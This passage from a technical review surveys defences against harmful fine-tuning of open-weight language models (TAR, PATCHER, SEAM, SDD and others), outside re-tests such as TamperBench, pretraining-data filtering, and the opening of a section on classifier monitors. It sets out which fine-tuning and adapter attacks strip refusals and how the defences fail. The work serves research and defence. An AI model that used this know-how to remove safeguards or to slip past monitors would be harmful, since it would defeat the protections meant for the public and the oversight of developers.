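The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible, it learned to make that loss jump in the first few steps of the attack, but the loss then quickly fell again. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training the model to have high entropy on hazardous text after the attack eventually blocked the simulated attacker for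 all 64 steps. For refusals, they used a preference loss, which falls as the attacked model comes to favour a refusal over a harmful answer.

The team tested each knowledge model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They then asked it multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

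| Knowledge removed | WMDP score, undefended | WMDP score, TAR before attack | WMDP score, TAR after attacks (average) | Other knowledge (MMLU), undefended | Other knowledge (MMLU), TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On biosecurity, the best of the older methods let the score climb back to 61.3%. The simulated attacks were clearly responsible for the new defence's resistance, because with the initial scrambling alone the score returned to 61.6%. But the defence also lowered scores on unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues could shrink that loss by reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1. The biosecurity model then kept an MMLU score of 62.5%, but its score on hazardous questions after the attacks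 was 39.9% instead of 35.2%.

Not all of the 26 attacks were new to the model. One type, which alternates between harmless and harmful data, had broken earlier versions of TAR, so the team added a similar attack to the training set. This reduced the score after attacks of that type from 58.7% to 29.7%. A developer can therefore patch a known weakness, but the result also suggests an attack nobody thought to simulate may do much better than the average in the table. For example, the simulated attacks always changed all the weights, and TAR's resistance to attacks that train low-rank adapters was uneven.

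The refusal model did less well. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it with five fine-tuning runs and measured the success rate of jailbreak prompts before and after. They ran the same test on several other defences, including R2D2 and circuit breakers.

| Model | Jailbreak success before fine-tuning | Jailbreak success after harmful fine-tuning | Conversation score out of 10, before |
|---|---|---|---|
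| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| The same with circuit breakers | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| The same with TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |
| R2D2 (on Zephyr 7B) | 25.0% | 78.3% | 6.0 |
| RepNoise (on Llama 2 7B) | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |

Circuit breakers gave by far the best protection before fine-tuning and the worst after it. TAR did the reverse. After harmful fine-tuning it was 8.6 points better than ordinary refusal training, but before fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against it about twice as often. This weaker initial protection, also seen in the toy example, would affect most users, since they never fine-tune the model on harmful data. It is hard to tell whether refusals are inherently harder to protect than gaps in knowledge, because the refusal model had only 100 outer steps of TAR training, while the knowledge models had 750.

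Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack used in training (the inner loop) between 8 and 64 steps, then ran a real attack of 1,000 steps. With a longer inner loop, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer. Training against 64 steps could hold off an attack many times as long, but this protection was less reliable than it first appeared. After outside researchers found that the outcome at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's data, the team discovered a software error that had let the test attacks reuse data orders from training. With the error corrected, resistance held consistently for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000.

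Ordinary customers could still fine-tune the protected models. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR blocked an attack, the model usually lost its other knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but they note that the loss could also affect a well-meaning customer whose data include some of the restricted material. A biology company, for example, might find that fine-tuning had made its model worse at unrelated tasks too.

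### Simpler stand-ins for the attack

Running a real fine-tuning attack inside the training loop takes a lot of computation, so several methods replace it with something cheaper.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs activations instead of weights. The idea is that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's activations, so a model trained to refuse despite such shifts should keep refusing afterwards. Each training step makes two passes through the network. The first finds the perturbation, across all layers, that most increases the loss on refusals, and the second trains the model with that perturbation in place. This resembles latent adversarial training, but it defends against a customer's data rather than against prompts. Huang and colleagues report much less harmful output after attacks, with little loss of ordinary performance. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) perturbs only some of the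 layers, because storing perturbations for every layer takes a lot of memory.

Booster takes a single harmful step. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the training penalises the amount by which that step lowers the loss on harmful answers. In symbols, with L_h for the harmful loss and θ′ for the weights after the step:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\bigl[L_h(\theta)-L_h(\theta')\bigr]$$

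L_align is the ordinary loss that keeps the model safe and useful. If the bracket is close to zero, the attacker's first step achieves almost nothing. We can infer little from this about the hundredth step, because by then the weights have moved to a point where the developer never measured the slope.

RepNoise trains the activations on harmful answers to look like random noise and raises the loss on those answers, without simulating an attacker. This leaves a fine-tuning attack less usable structure from which to rebuild the behaviour. In TAR's refusal test, however, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model after harmful fine-tuning, so evidently much of that structure was still there or easy to relearn.

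AntiDote trains a second network to act as the attacker. This network takes the model's activations as input and produces a harmful low-rank adapter without a fine-tuning run. The model learns to stay safe with the adapter attached. Training alternates between the two networks, so the attacks can adapt as the defence improves. But all the attacks are adapters, and someone who downloads the weights can change them in other ways.

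### Models meant to break under attack

Self-destructing defences accept that an attacker may succeed in lowering the harmful loss. They try to tie that success to a loss of general ability. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, trace the idea to work by Henderson and colleagues in 2023, and their own version, SEAM, shows most directly how it is supposed to work. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss L_b on harmless ones. An attacker's step of size η moves the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the harmless loss approximately as follows:

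$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_h)\;\approx\;L_b(\theta)\;-\;\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, and the attacker's step makes the model worse at harmless tasks. SEAM therefore adds the cosine of the angle between the gradients to the training loss, so that training pushes them towards opposite directions. A second term raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way, and a third trains refusals to keep the model stable. The exact gradient of the cosine requires second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights. They prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to the size of the shift.

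They report that weak attacks on SEAM models produce little harmful output and that strong ones make the model collapse, while fine-tuning for legitimate tasks still works. The defence could fail because the formula holds only for one small step from the released weights. After many steps both gradients have changed, and nothing in the released model keeps them opposed. Innocent customers could also damage their own product by fine-tuning on a harmless dataset that pushes the weights in much the same direction as harmful data.

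*SDD* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, uses a simpler trap. The developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with well-written text about something else, so that a question about explosives might get advice on growing tomatoes. An attacker has to undo this training to make the model comply, and Chen and colleagues report that doing so markedly lowers the model's general ability. They also say that the method does not affect benign users. But someone who asks a borderline question in good faith gets a confident, irrelevant answer with no explanation, whereas an ordinary model would at least refuse openly.

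### PATCHER: longer attacks, reused

TAR's results suggest making the simulated attack longer, but TAR runs a new attack for every outer step, so the cost rises with the length. Researchers based mostly at Tsinghua University found a way around this in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Their method, PATCHER, keeps the result of one long attack and trains against it many times:

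1. In the attack stage, copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 300 steps. Subtract the original weights from the result. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
2. In the defence stage, update the original weights 1,000 times. Each time, add the same δ to the weights to see how the attacked model would behave.
3. Start again from the improved weights with a new attack. The main experiments use 15 rounds.

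This takes 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defence updates, compared with 4.5 million if each update used a fresh 300-step attack. The researchers also built a version that kept most of the protection while running the two stages at the same time on separate chips, using a slightly outdated attack vector.

The defence stage minimises an interpolated loss:

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta)\;=\;\alpha\,L(\theta+\delta)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta)$$

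L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The main experiments used α = 0.5, which gives the equal mixture from the toy example. As in the toy, the real model's losses with and without the attack were almost equal at this value, and at higher values the loss was lower with the attack. In the toy, α = 1 puts the weight at 5, where the model is perfectly safe after the attack but does badly in normal use. PATCHER models trained with α = 1 sometimes wrote incoherent text.

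The real model did better than the toy in another respect. Over successive rounds, its loss on safe answers before the simulated attack fell, and the loss rose more slowly during the attack. Training had apparently found a flatter region, which the toy loss doesn't have. The model was not merely memorising one attack vector, because each round used a new attack on freshly drawn data.

### What the two propositions establish

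The Tsinghua researchers support both of their design choices with a proposition about the gradient. Let g be the exact gradient that would best prepare the model for the real attack, and ĝ the approximate gradient used in training. The relative error is σ = ‖ĝ − g‖/‖g‖. When σ is below 1, a small enough training step is guaranteed to improve the model's safety loss after the attack, and the guarantee gets stronger as σ shrinks.

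The first proposition concerns a mismatch in length. Suppose that the real attack takes T_test steps and the simulated one T_train steps, no more than T_test, both with learning rate η. Then for small η:

$$\sigma\;\le\;\eta\,\bigl(M_-\,T_{\text{test}}\;+\;M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\bigr)\;+\;O(\eta^2)$$

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses, respectively, can change as the weights move, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The bound combines two errors. The first comes from treating the attack as a fixed shift, as TAR also does, and remains even if the simulated attack has exactly the right length. The second arises because training measures the safe gradient partway along the attacker's path instead of at its end. Each step missing from the simulated attack adds at most about ηM₊G to the error, so a longer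 simulated attack tightens the bound until its length matches that of the real attack.

The second proposition concerns reuse. Suppose now that both attacks take T steps, and that the developer has made k defence updates since computing the attack vector. Then:

$$\sigma\;\le\;B_\eta\;+\;\eta^2 M_- M_+\,T\,k\;+\;O(\eta^3)$$

B_η does not depend on k and is roughly ηM₋T. Reuse therefore appears only in a term with η squared, which is small when η is small. The ratio of that term to B_η is about ηM₊k, so the effect of reuse stays minor only while k is well below 1/(ηM₊). The experiments are consistent with this. When the researchers raised k from 200 to 500, the attack success rate on one test set rose only from 8.8% to 11.0%, but at 1,000 it reached 18.2%. The main results all use 1,000, so PATCHER can do somewhat better than they show if the developer refreshes the attack more often.

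Both propositions assume that the real attacker and the simulation use the same harmful data, learning rate and plain gradient descent. The experiments instead used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. The propositions bound the error in a training gradient, not the harm an attacked model can do. They give a reason to simulate longer attacks and to reuse them, but no guarantee of safety against any attacker.

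### How well PATCHER held in its developers' tests

Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open-weight model. The researchers started from a version without safety training and applied each defence to it. They then fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of which one-fifth was harmful and the rest school mathematics. The harmful part came from one of three collections. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used other examples from the first, BeaverTails, and nothing from the other two. Afterwards the researchers put harmful requests to each model. On those from AdvBench, a standard test set, the attack success rates were:

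| Defence | After fine-tuning on BeaverTails | After PKU-SafeRLHF | After Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

Against the kind of data it trained on, PATCHER cut the success rate by about two-thirds. Against Toxic-DPO, the difference was less than five points. On two other sets of requests, PATCHER's lead after Toxic-DPO was larger, at 9.5 and 13.8 points, so some protection carried over. Still, the developer has to guess in advance which data an attacker will choose.

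The poor figures for the rival methods call for some caution. The researchers changed TAR's number of outer steps and used a much smaller batch size than its developers had. On Llama 3 8B, where they used the model that TAR's developers had released, TAR beat ordinary training on two of the three sets of requests. The 91.2% therefore reflects this particular run more than TAR itself. Vaccine's result is more puzzling. The Tsinghua researchers argue that defences designed for fine-tuning services, as Vaccine was, fail because they prepare for small, constrained changes such as adapters. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vaccine also did worse than ordinary training when the researchers attacked it with adapters.

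A bigger doubt is that the headline figures come from a single judge, the language model Qwen3-Max, which scored each answer from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as harmful. The researchers repeated the BeaverTails comparison with four other judges. Averaged over the three sets of requests, Qwen3-Max rated 51% of answers harmful after ordinary training and 21% after PATCHER, a gap of 30 points. The other four rated 13.5% to 21.6% harmful after ordinary training and 10.2% to 16.9% after PATCHER, a gap of only 3 to 6 points. PATCHER came first under every judge, so it probably does help, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. A student who labelled a sample of the answers by hand agreed with about three-quarters or more of Qwen3-Max's harmful verdicts. This suggests the original judge is reasonable, but the check relied on one person and does not explain why the other four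 judges were so much more lenient towards ordinary training.

PATCHER also left larger models less safe than smaller ones. After the BeaverTails attack, the AdvBench success rate was 33.1% on Qwen3-4B and 56.4% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 56.2% and 90.7% for ordinary training. The reduction in percentage points was about the same for the largest model as for the smallest, but a model that complies with more than half of harmful requests is not safe in practice. The strongest open-weight models are over a hundred times larger than any of these, and nobody has shown how well PATCHER works at that size.

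The researchers then tried attacks that differed from the simulated one, and the results depended on the attack's strength and direction, as in the toy example. When the attacker took larger steps than in the simulation, the average success rate against PATCHER rose from 21% to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% against ordinary training. In four tests with a different training objective, PATCHER did somewhat better than ordinary training in two and slightly worse in the other two. In one of the worse cases, the attack success rate was 28.1% against PATCHER and 21.3% against ordinary training. Shortening the simulated attack to 50 steps removed most of the benefit. Lengthening it helped up to about 300 steps but not much beyond, presumably because a long simulated attack eventually diverges from the real one.

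The harmless part of the data also affected the results. When the researchers replaced the mathematics with general instructions and left the harmful fifth unchanged, PATCHER's average success rate doubled to 42.8%, and its lead over ordinary training shrank from 30 points to 6. This matters for customised models because many customers would use data closer to general instructions than to school mathematics.

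PATCHER is designed to resist changes to the weights and never trains on hostile prompts, but it also resisted some prompt attacks. An automated search for hostile text succeeded against it 15% of the time, compared with 53.5% for ordinary training and 47% for latent adversarial training. When a second language model rewrote the requests, attacks succeeded about equally often against PATCHER (53.5%) and latent adversarial training (55%). If these results hold on larger models, one round of training might defend against both weight changes and hostile prompts, whereas circuit breakers and TAR each did well against one and badly against the other.

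PATCHER models learned from harmless data about as well as the others. After fine-tuning on a mixture with general instructions, they scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for ordinary training. A PATCHER model fine-tuned with a small low-rank adapter solved only 16.6% of the mathematics problems, but PATCHER does not seem to be the cause, since the model with ordinary training solved 16.0% in the same test. The PATCHER result led the researchers to worry that training against changes to the weights makes such adapters less effective for ordinary customers, but Booster's score of 8.0% is stronger evidence of that. None of these tests measures how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, which was a problem with several defences against hostile prompts.

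Attack success rates stayed lower with PATCHER than with ordinary training as the researchers lengthened the real attack on a fixed set of data, but the protection weakened with larger harmful datasets. Zloczower and colleagues did not test PATCHER, but they found that long enough harmful fine-tuning eroded all six defences they tested, including Vaccine, Booster and SDD.

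## Independent tests of models trained to resist modification

The developers of a defence choose which attacks to test it with, but once the weights are public, anyone can try others. Even simple fine-tuning attacks can vary in their data, the number of steps, and whether they change all the weights or train an adapter. A defence can withstand every combination its developers tried and still fail against one they didn't. Outside testers therefore try more combinations, adapt the attack to the defence, and look at the most harmful result as well as the average.

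Testers also need to check that the attacked model still works. Fine-tuning can make a model comply with nearly every harmful request while destroying its knowledge, which leaves its answers of little use to a criminal. Counting this as a successful attack makes the defence look worse than it is.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare a good claim about a safeguard's durability to the rating of a safe in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts. Developers of language models can make similarly limited claims, as long as they state the limits and test rigorously within them.

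### Repeating the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google tested whether two defences, TAR and RepNoise, worked as their developers claimed. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and RepNoise makes a model's activations on harmful text resemble noise. The team attacked the developers' released models only by fine-tuning, which both defences were built to withstand, and checked their set-up with the developers.

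RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test program always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range of these runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful attack left the model almost as harmful as Llama 2 without the defence.

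TAR had the same problem. Its developers had reported that two attacks recovered none of the biological knowledge TAR was meant to remove, and that a third recovered part of it, raising the model's score on the WMDP questions to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, and TAR's developers now also report that results at that length vary from run to run.

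This matters because an attacker can simply try again. If a single run breaks the defence with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs breaks it is:

$$P \;=\; 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each run of an attack independently has a 30% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one of five runs breaks it is 83%. A developer who reports one run, or an average over several, will therefore overstate the protection against anyone willing to repeat the attack.

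Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with a widely used training program in place of the developers' own. This made the attacks more reliable, and RepNoise then did no better than no defence. A small change to the training schedule had a similar effect on TAR. The team traced this to the first few steps of an attack, when a TAR model's gradients become extremely large and often destabilise the attacker's training. They suspect that much of TAR's protection comes from this instability. If so, TAR would do little to stop an attack that remains stable.

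TAR's headline figure was an average, so it also hid some failures. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, it covered 28 attacks on the biosecurity model, 20 of which were variations of one procedure on one dataset. Only two of the attacks trained adapters, although both teams had found that adapters could get past the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 27% on the hazardous questions and two raise it to 60%. The average is 29%, barely above guessing, but anyone who downloads the model can use one of the two attacks that work.

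TAR's developers answered questions about the set-up and also asked for results on a corrected model. They had released it after Qi and colleagues tested the first one, because biology texts had accidentally been included in the data meant to preserve ordinary knowledge. The scores above 60% are for the corrected model.

### Hidden knowledge and lost abilities

The first TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP, no better than guessing, when testers compared the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answer from each reply, the score rose above 45% with the same weights. The corrected model no longer had this weakness, but the first result shows that a low score can reflect an unusual way of answering rather than missing knowledge.

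Fine-tuning on harmless data gave stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there. If a model has really lost some knowledge, training on data that do not contain it should not bring it back. But the corrected TAR model recovered most of its score on the hazardous questions after fine-tuning on the general data that its developers had used to preserve ordinary abilities. RepNoise largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, some picked for their tendency to weaken safeguards. A customer could therefore undo either defence by accident and see nothing suspicious in the training data.

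TAR also did more damage than its developers' tests had shown. They had measured the loss of ordinary knowledge mainly with MMLU. The December 2024 preprint of the re-test reports results on a wider range of tasks for the corrected biosecurity model:

| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct | The same with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
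| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The mathematics score fell sharply because the model often produced nonsense. It also gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" TAR made the model answer harmful requests on other subjects more often, perhaps because the additional training had weakened its ordinary refusals.

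Qi and colleagues would count a defence as progress if it protected customers who fine-tune on ordinary data, even if it failed against a determined attacker, as long as its developers claimed no more than that. On their evidence, however, neither TAR nor RepNoise reliably provides even this protection.

### How much fine-tuning a defence withstands

In a review of the field, Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result under outside testing is only several hundred training steps. Each step usually processes a batch of examples. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take about 313 steps, so RepNoise's claim and the outside figure could describe much the same amount of training. Later accounts sometimes give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

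The contrast holds for TAR because its developers stated their claim in steps. Qi and colleagues quote an early version of the TAR paper as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The final version, published by Tamirisa and colleagues in 2025, claims only "hundreds of steps".

Several hundred steps is a low barrier, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether collecting suitable harmful data would hold an attacker back more than computing time does. They also observe that defences that last longer tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency considerably, as TAR did.

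### TamperBench: many attacks on many models

Qi and colleagues studied two defences in detail, while Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare more defences under the same rules. Their main experiment with TamperBench covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened using TAR, circuit breakers, CRL (an extension of circuit breakers), latent adversarial training, and a method that simulates the removal of refusals during training.

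The researchers tested each model against nine threats. Two involved fine-tuning on harmless data, one by updating all the weights and the other by using an adapter. Six were kinds of harmful fine-tuning, three of which taught the model to comply with particular jailbreaks. The last perturbed the model's internal activity while it answered, without changing its weights.

Hossain and colleagues ran their search over 40 combinations of settings for every pair of model and threat, about 7,500 attacks in all. They selected the result for each pair as follows, for a model m and an attack a with settings h:

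$$S(m,a)\;=\;\max_{h}\;\mathrm{SR}(m_{a,h})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad U(m_{a,h})\;\ge\;0.9\,U(m)$$

SR is the StrongREJECT score, the 0 to 1 rating of harmful answers described earlier. U is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. An attack could lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its starting value, so a model that began at 0.45 had to stay above about 0.405.

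The condition changed the results considerably. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. MMLU-Pro is also a reasonable stand-in for other abilities, because when an attack lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, its scores for conversation, programming, mathematics and following instructions usually fell by at least as much.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Those with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in the worst case. A form of fine-tuning on jailbreaks was the most damaging attack for 14 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained an adapter, so a defence that stopped only the most damaging attack would achieve little.

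CRL, one of the hardened models, lost its advantage under malicious attacks, with the same 0.85 average as the undefended model. Harmless fine-tuning also made the other models more harmful, with minimal loss of ability, so the risk to ordinary customers is not limited to one model or dataset.

TAR lowered the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this loss came from formatting, since 22% of its responses lacked the required answer letter, but using a grader that accepted such responses raised the score only to 0.24. Some of TAR's apparent protection may also come from this damage, because vague or unconvincing answers score lower on StrongREJECT and a weakened model is likely to write more of them.

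The worst case may still understate how much work TAR creates for an attacker. A second automated judge gave TAR an average score of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. An attacker without the patience to search for good settings might well give up or settle for a less harmful model.

The TamperBench team included developers of CRL and latent adversarial training, two of the defences it tested, so the benchmark was not fully independent. This is unlikely to explain the results, because neither method did well against malicious attacks.

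### Rebuilding the defences, and weakening the attack

A released model may represent its method poorly, so Hossain and colleagues also built their own hardened models. They applied seven methods, each with its developers' default settings, to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then repeated the full set of attacks.

| Defence | Result under malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
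| TAR | Average reduced from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with no effect on the other two |
| Targeted Vaccine, CTRL | Average still at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores the defences had cut from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

SDD's result is especially informative because SDD is meant to ruin a model's general ability when someone attacks it. Attacks counted only if they preserved nine-tenths of that ability, so the search evidently found settings that did harm without triggering that loss. The failure of the CTRL models is less informative about CTRL, which works by curating the training data, because a model trained on the same mixture of data without that curation did just as badly.

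Several of these defences were designed for milder threats, such as a customer's dataset that contains a few harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They also tuned the defences, in three stages:

1. Search for the most damaging form of the weakened attack on the undefended model.
2. Try different settings of the defence against that attack, and keep those that leave the model least harmful.
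3. Search again for the best weakened and full-strength attacks on the resulting model.

The third stage keeps the comparison fair by letting the attacker adapt to the tuned defence. Against the weakened attack, tuned Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR cut the score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning usually reduced the damage to general ability as well. Booster lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with its default settings and by 8 after tuning.

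Against full-strength harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82. Tuned defences may therefore be worth having on a provider's fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit how long training runs and screen out most harmful data. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither after release.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a shorter search of 30 trials on two larger models and found them no harder to attack. Under harmful fine-tuning with an adapter, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning on jailbreaks gave almost the same score for both sizes of Qwen3, 0.88 and 0.89. The larger models had only their developers' ordinary training, so the test doesn't show whether any added defence works better at that size.

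TamperBench did not include PATCHER, so the evidence for that method still comes from its developers' own tests. Attackers also have options other than fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences built against fine-tuning can fail against modifications that require fewer resources, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests limited to fine-tuning give an incomplete picture of tamper resistance.

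### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The defences tested so far try to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered texts related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model acquires most of its knowledge. An attacker then has to teach the finished model the missing material rather than uncover it. Harmless fine-tuning should not restore the knowledge either, unless the model can piece it together from innocent facts, which Casper and colleagues regard as an open question.

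According to a review by Casper and colleagues, filtered models can resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, compared with several hundred for the best defences under outside testing. The higher figure comes from the developers of the filtering methods, and Casper and O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the review. TAR proved less resistant than first claimed when it was examined more closely, so the figure for filtering also needs an outside test. TamperBench can evaluate filtered models, but its published experiments covered only defences based on refusal.

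O'Brien and colleagues' filtering procedure used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. It worked in several stages and kept computation low by removing many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Mistakes take more computation to correct, since a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to train the model again. Because filtering has to happen before training, a host or customer who starts from a finished model cannot add this defence.

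Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. The evidence Casper and colleagues review supports filtering for whole areas of science or engineering, but much less for narrow scientific topics. It does not produce a lasting tendency to refuse or to avoid abusive language, since a model needs little specialist knowledge to be abusive. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, so a model that had never read about software vulnerabilities would be a poor security assistant. Filtering can fail even in a promising area. OpenAI's researchers found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues think the details of the procedure may matter a great deal.

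A more fundamental limit is that a model can use dangerous information without remembering it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer, it could still answer questions about biological threats. This matters more as people connect models to web search. A filtered model might be worse at finding the right source, as an untrained person would be, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Circuit breakers helped against supplied texts in the released model, but stopped working after tampering. An attacker who both modifies the model and supplies the missing knowledge can therefore get past filtering and circuit breakers combined.

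### Testing what a modified model could do

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the safeguards and test how dangerous the model would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss before release to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

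TamperBench measures how readily a modified model complies with harmful requests, and every model tested so far complies readily. OpenAI's test assesses whether that compliance would give anyone a dangerous ability. If not, the developer can publish the weights even though the refusals will not last; otherwise, it can keep the model closed or release it in stages. The test does not prevent modification, so it protects people only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result.

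The test's value depends on how hard the testers try. A weak attack would make a model look safe, and here the developer was testing a product it hoped to release. The result can also go out of date. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model on a few examples and letting it reason over several rounds can raise its abilities well above the advertised level. Later users may combine such methods with better tools than the testers had, and by then the developer cannot withdraw the weights.

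Few developers publish anything comparable. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found no public sign that the leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test how dangerous their models are once the safeguards are gone. They note that Meta generally does not report quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Their toolkit lets outsiders compare an open-weight model's safety with and without an attack. The comparison amounts to a subtraction:

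$$\text{safety gap}\;=\;D(\text{modified model})\;-\;D(\text{released model})$$

D is how much dangerous help a user can get from a model. If the released model refuses nearly all harmful requests, its D is close to zero, and the gap between it and the modified model is about as large as the modified model's dangerous abilities. A test of the released model alone would miss almost all of those abilities.

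The gap should therefore widen with model size even if refusals are equally easy to remove at every size. In TamperBench, refusals were about as easy to remove from models with 32 and 70 billion weights as from those with 8 billion, but larger models generally contain more knowledge and perform better at reasoning, so the same modification produces a more dangerous assistant. A StrongREJECT score measures only part of this difference, because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a convincing answer may be wrong.

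## Experiments on screening prompts and answers

Fine-tuning can make a model answer almost any harmful request, but the provider or host can still use a monitor to block its answers. However, developers train and calibrate a monitor for one model and one kind of traffic, and customisation can change both.

### One request through a monitored system

Suppose a company offers a chemistry tutor on a provider's service, and a student asks how a certain reaction works. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor that Anthropic tested around its Claude models. It would handle the request like this:

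1. Before the main model answers, a classifier reads the prompt on its own and scores it.
2. As the main model writes, the classifier reads the growing answer together with the prompt and updates the score after each batch of tokens.
3. If the score stays below a threshold, the student gets the whole answer. If it crosses the threshold at any point, the system stops the answer there.

A provider can also use milder responses than blocking. It can flag the exchange for a person to review, or log it and look for patterns across many requests from the same account.

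Judging a partial answer is harder than judging a finished one, because a harmful answer may begin with a harmless introduction. Judging only finished answers would avoid this problem but delay every reply.

### Guard models with fixed categories and with written policies

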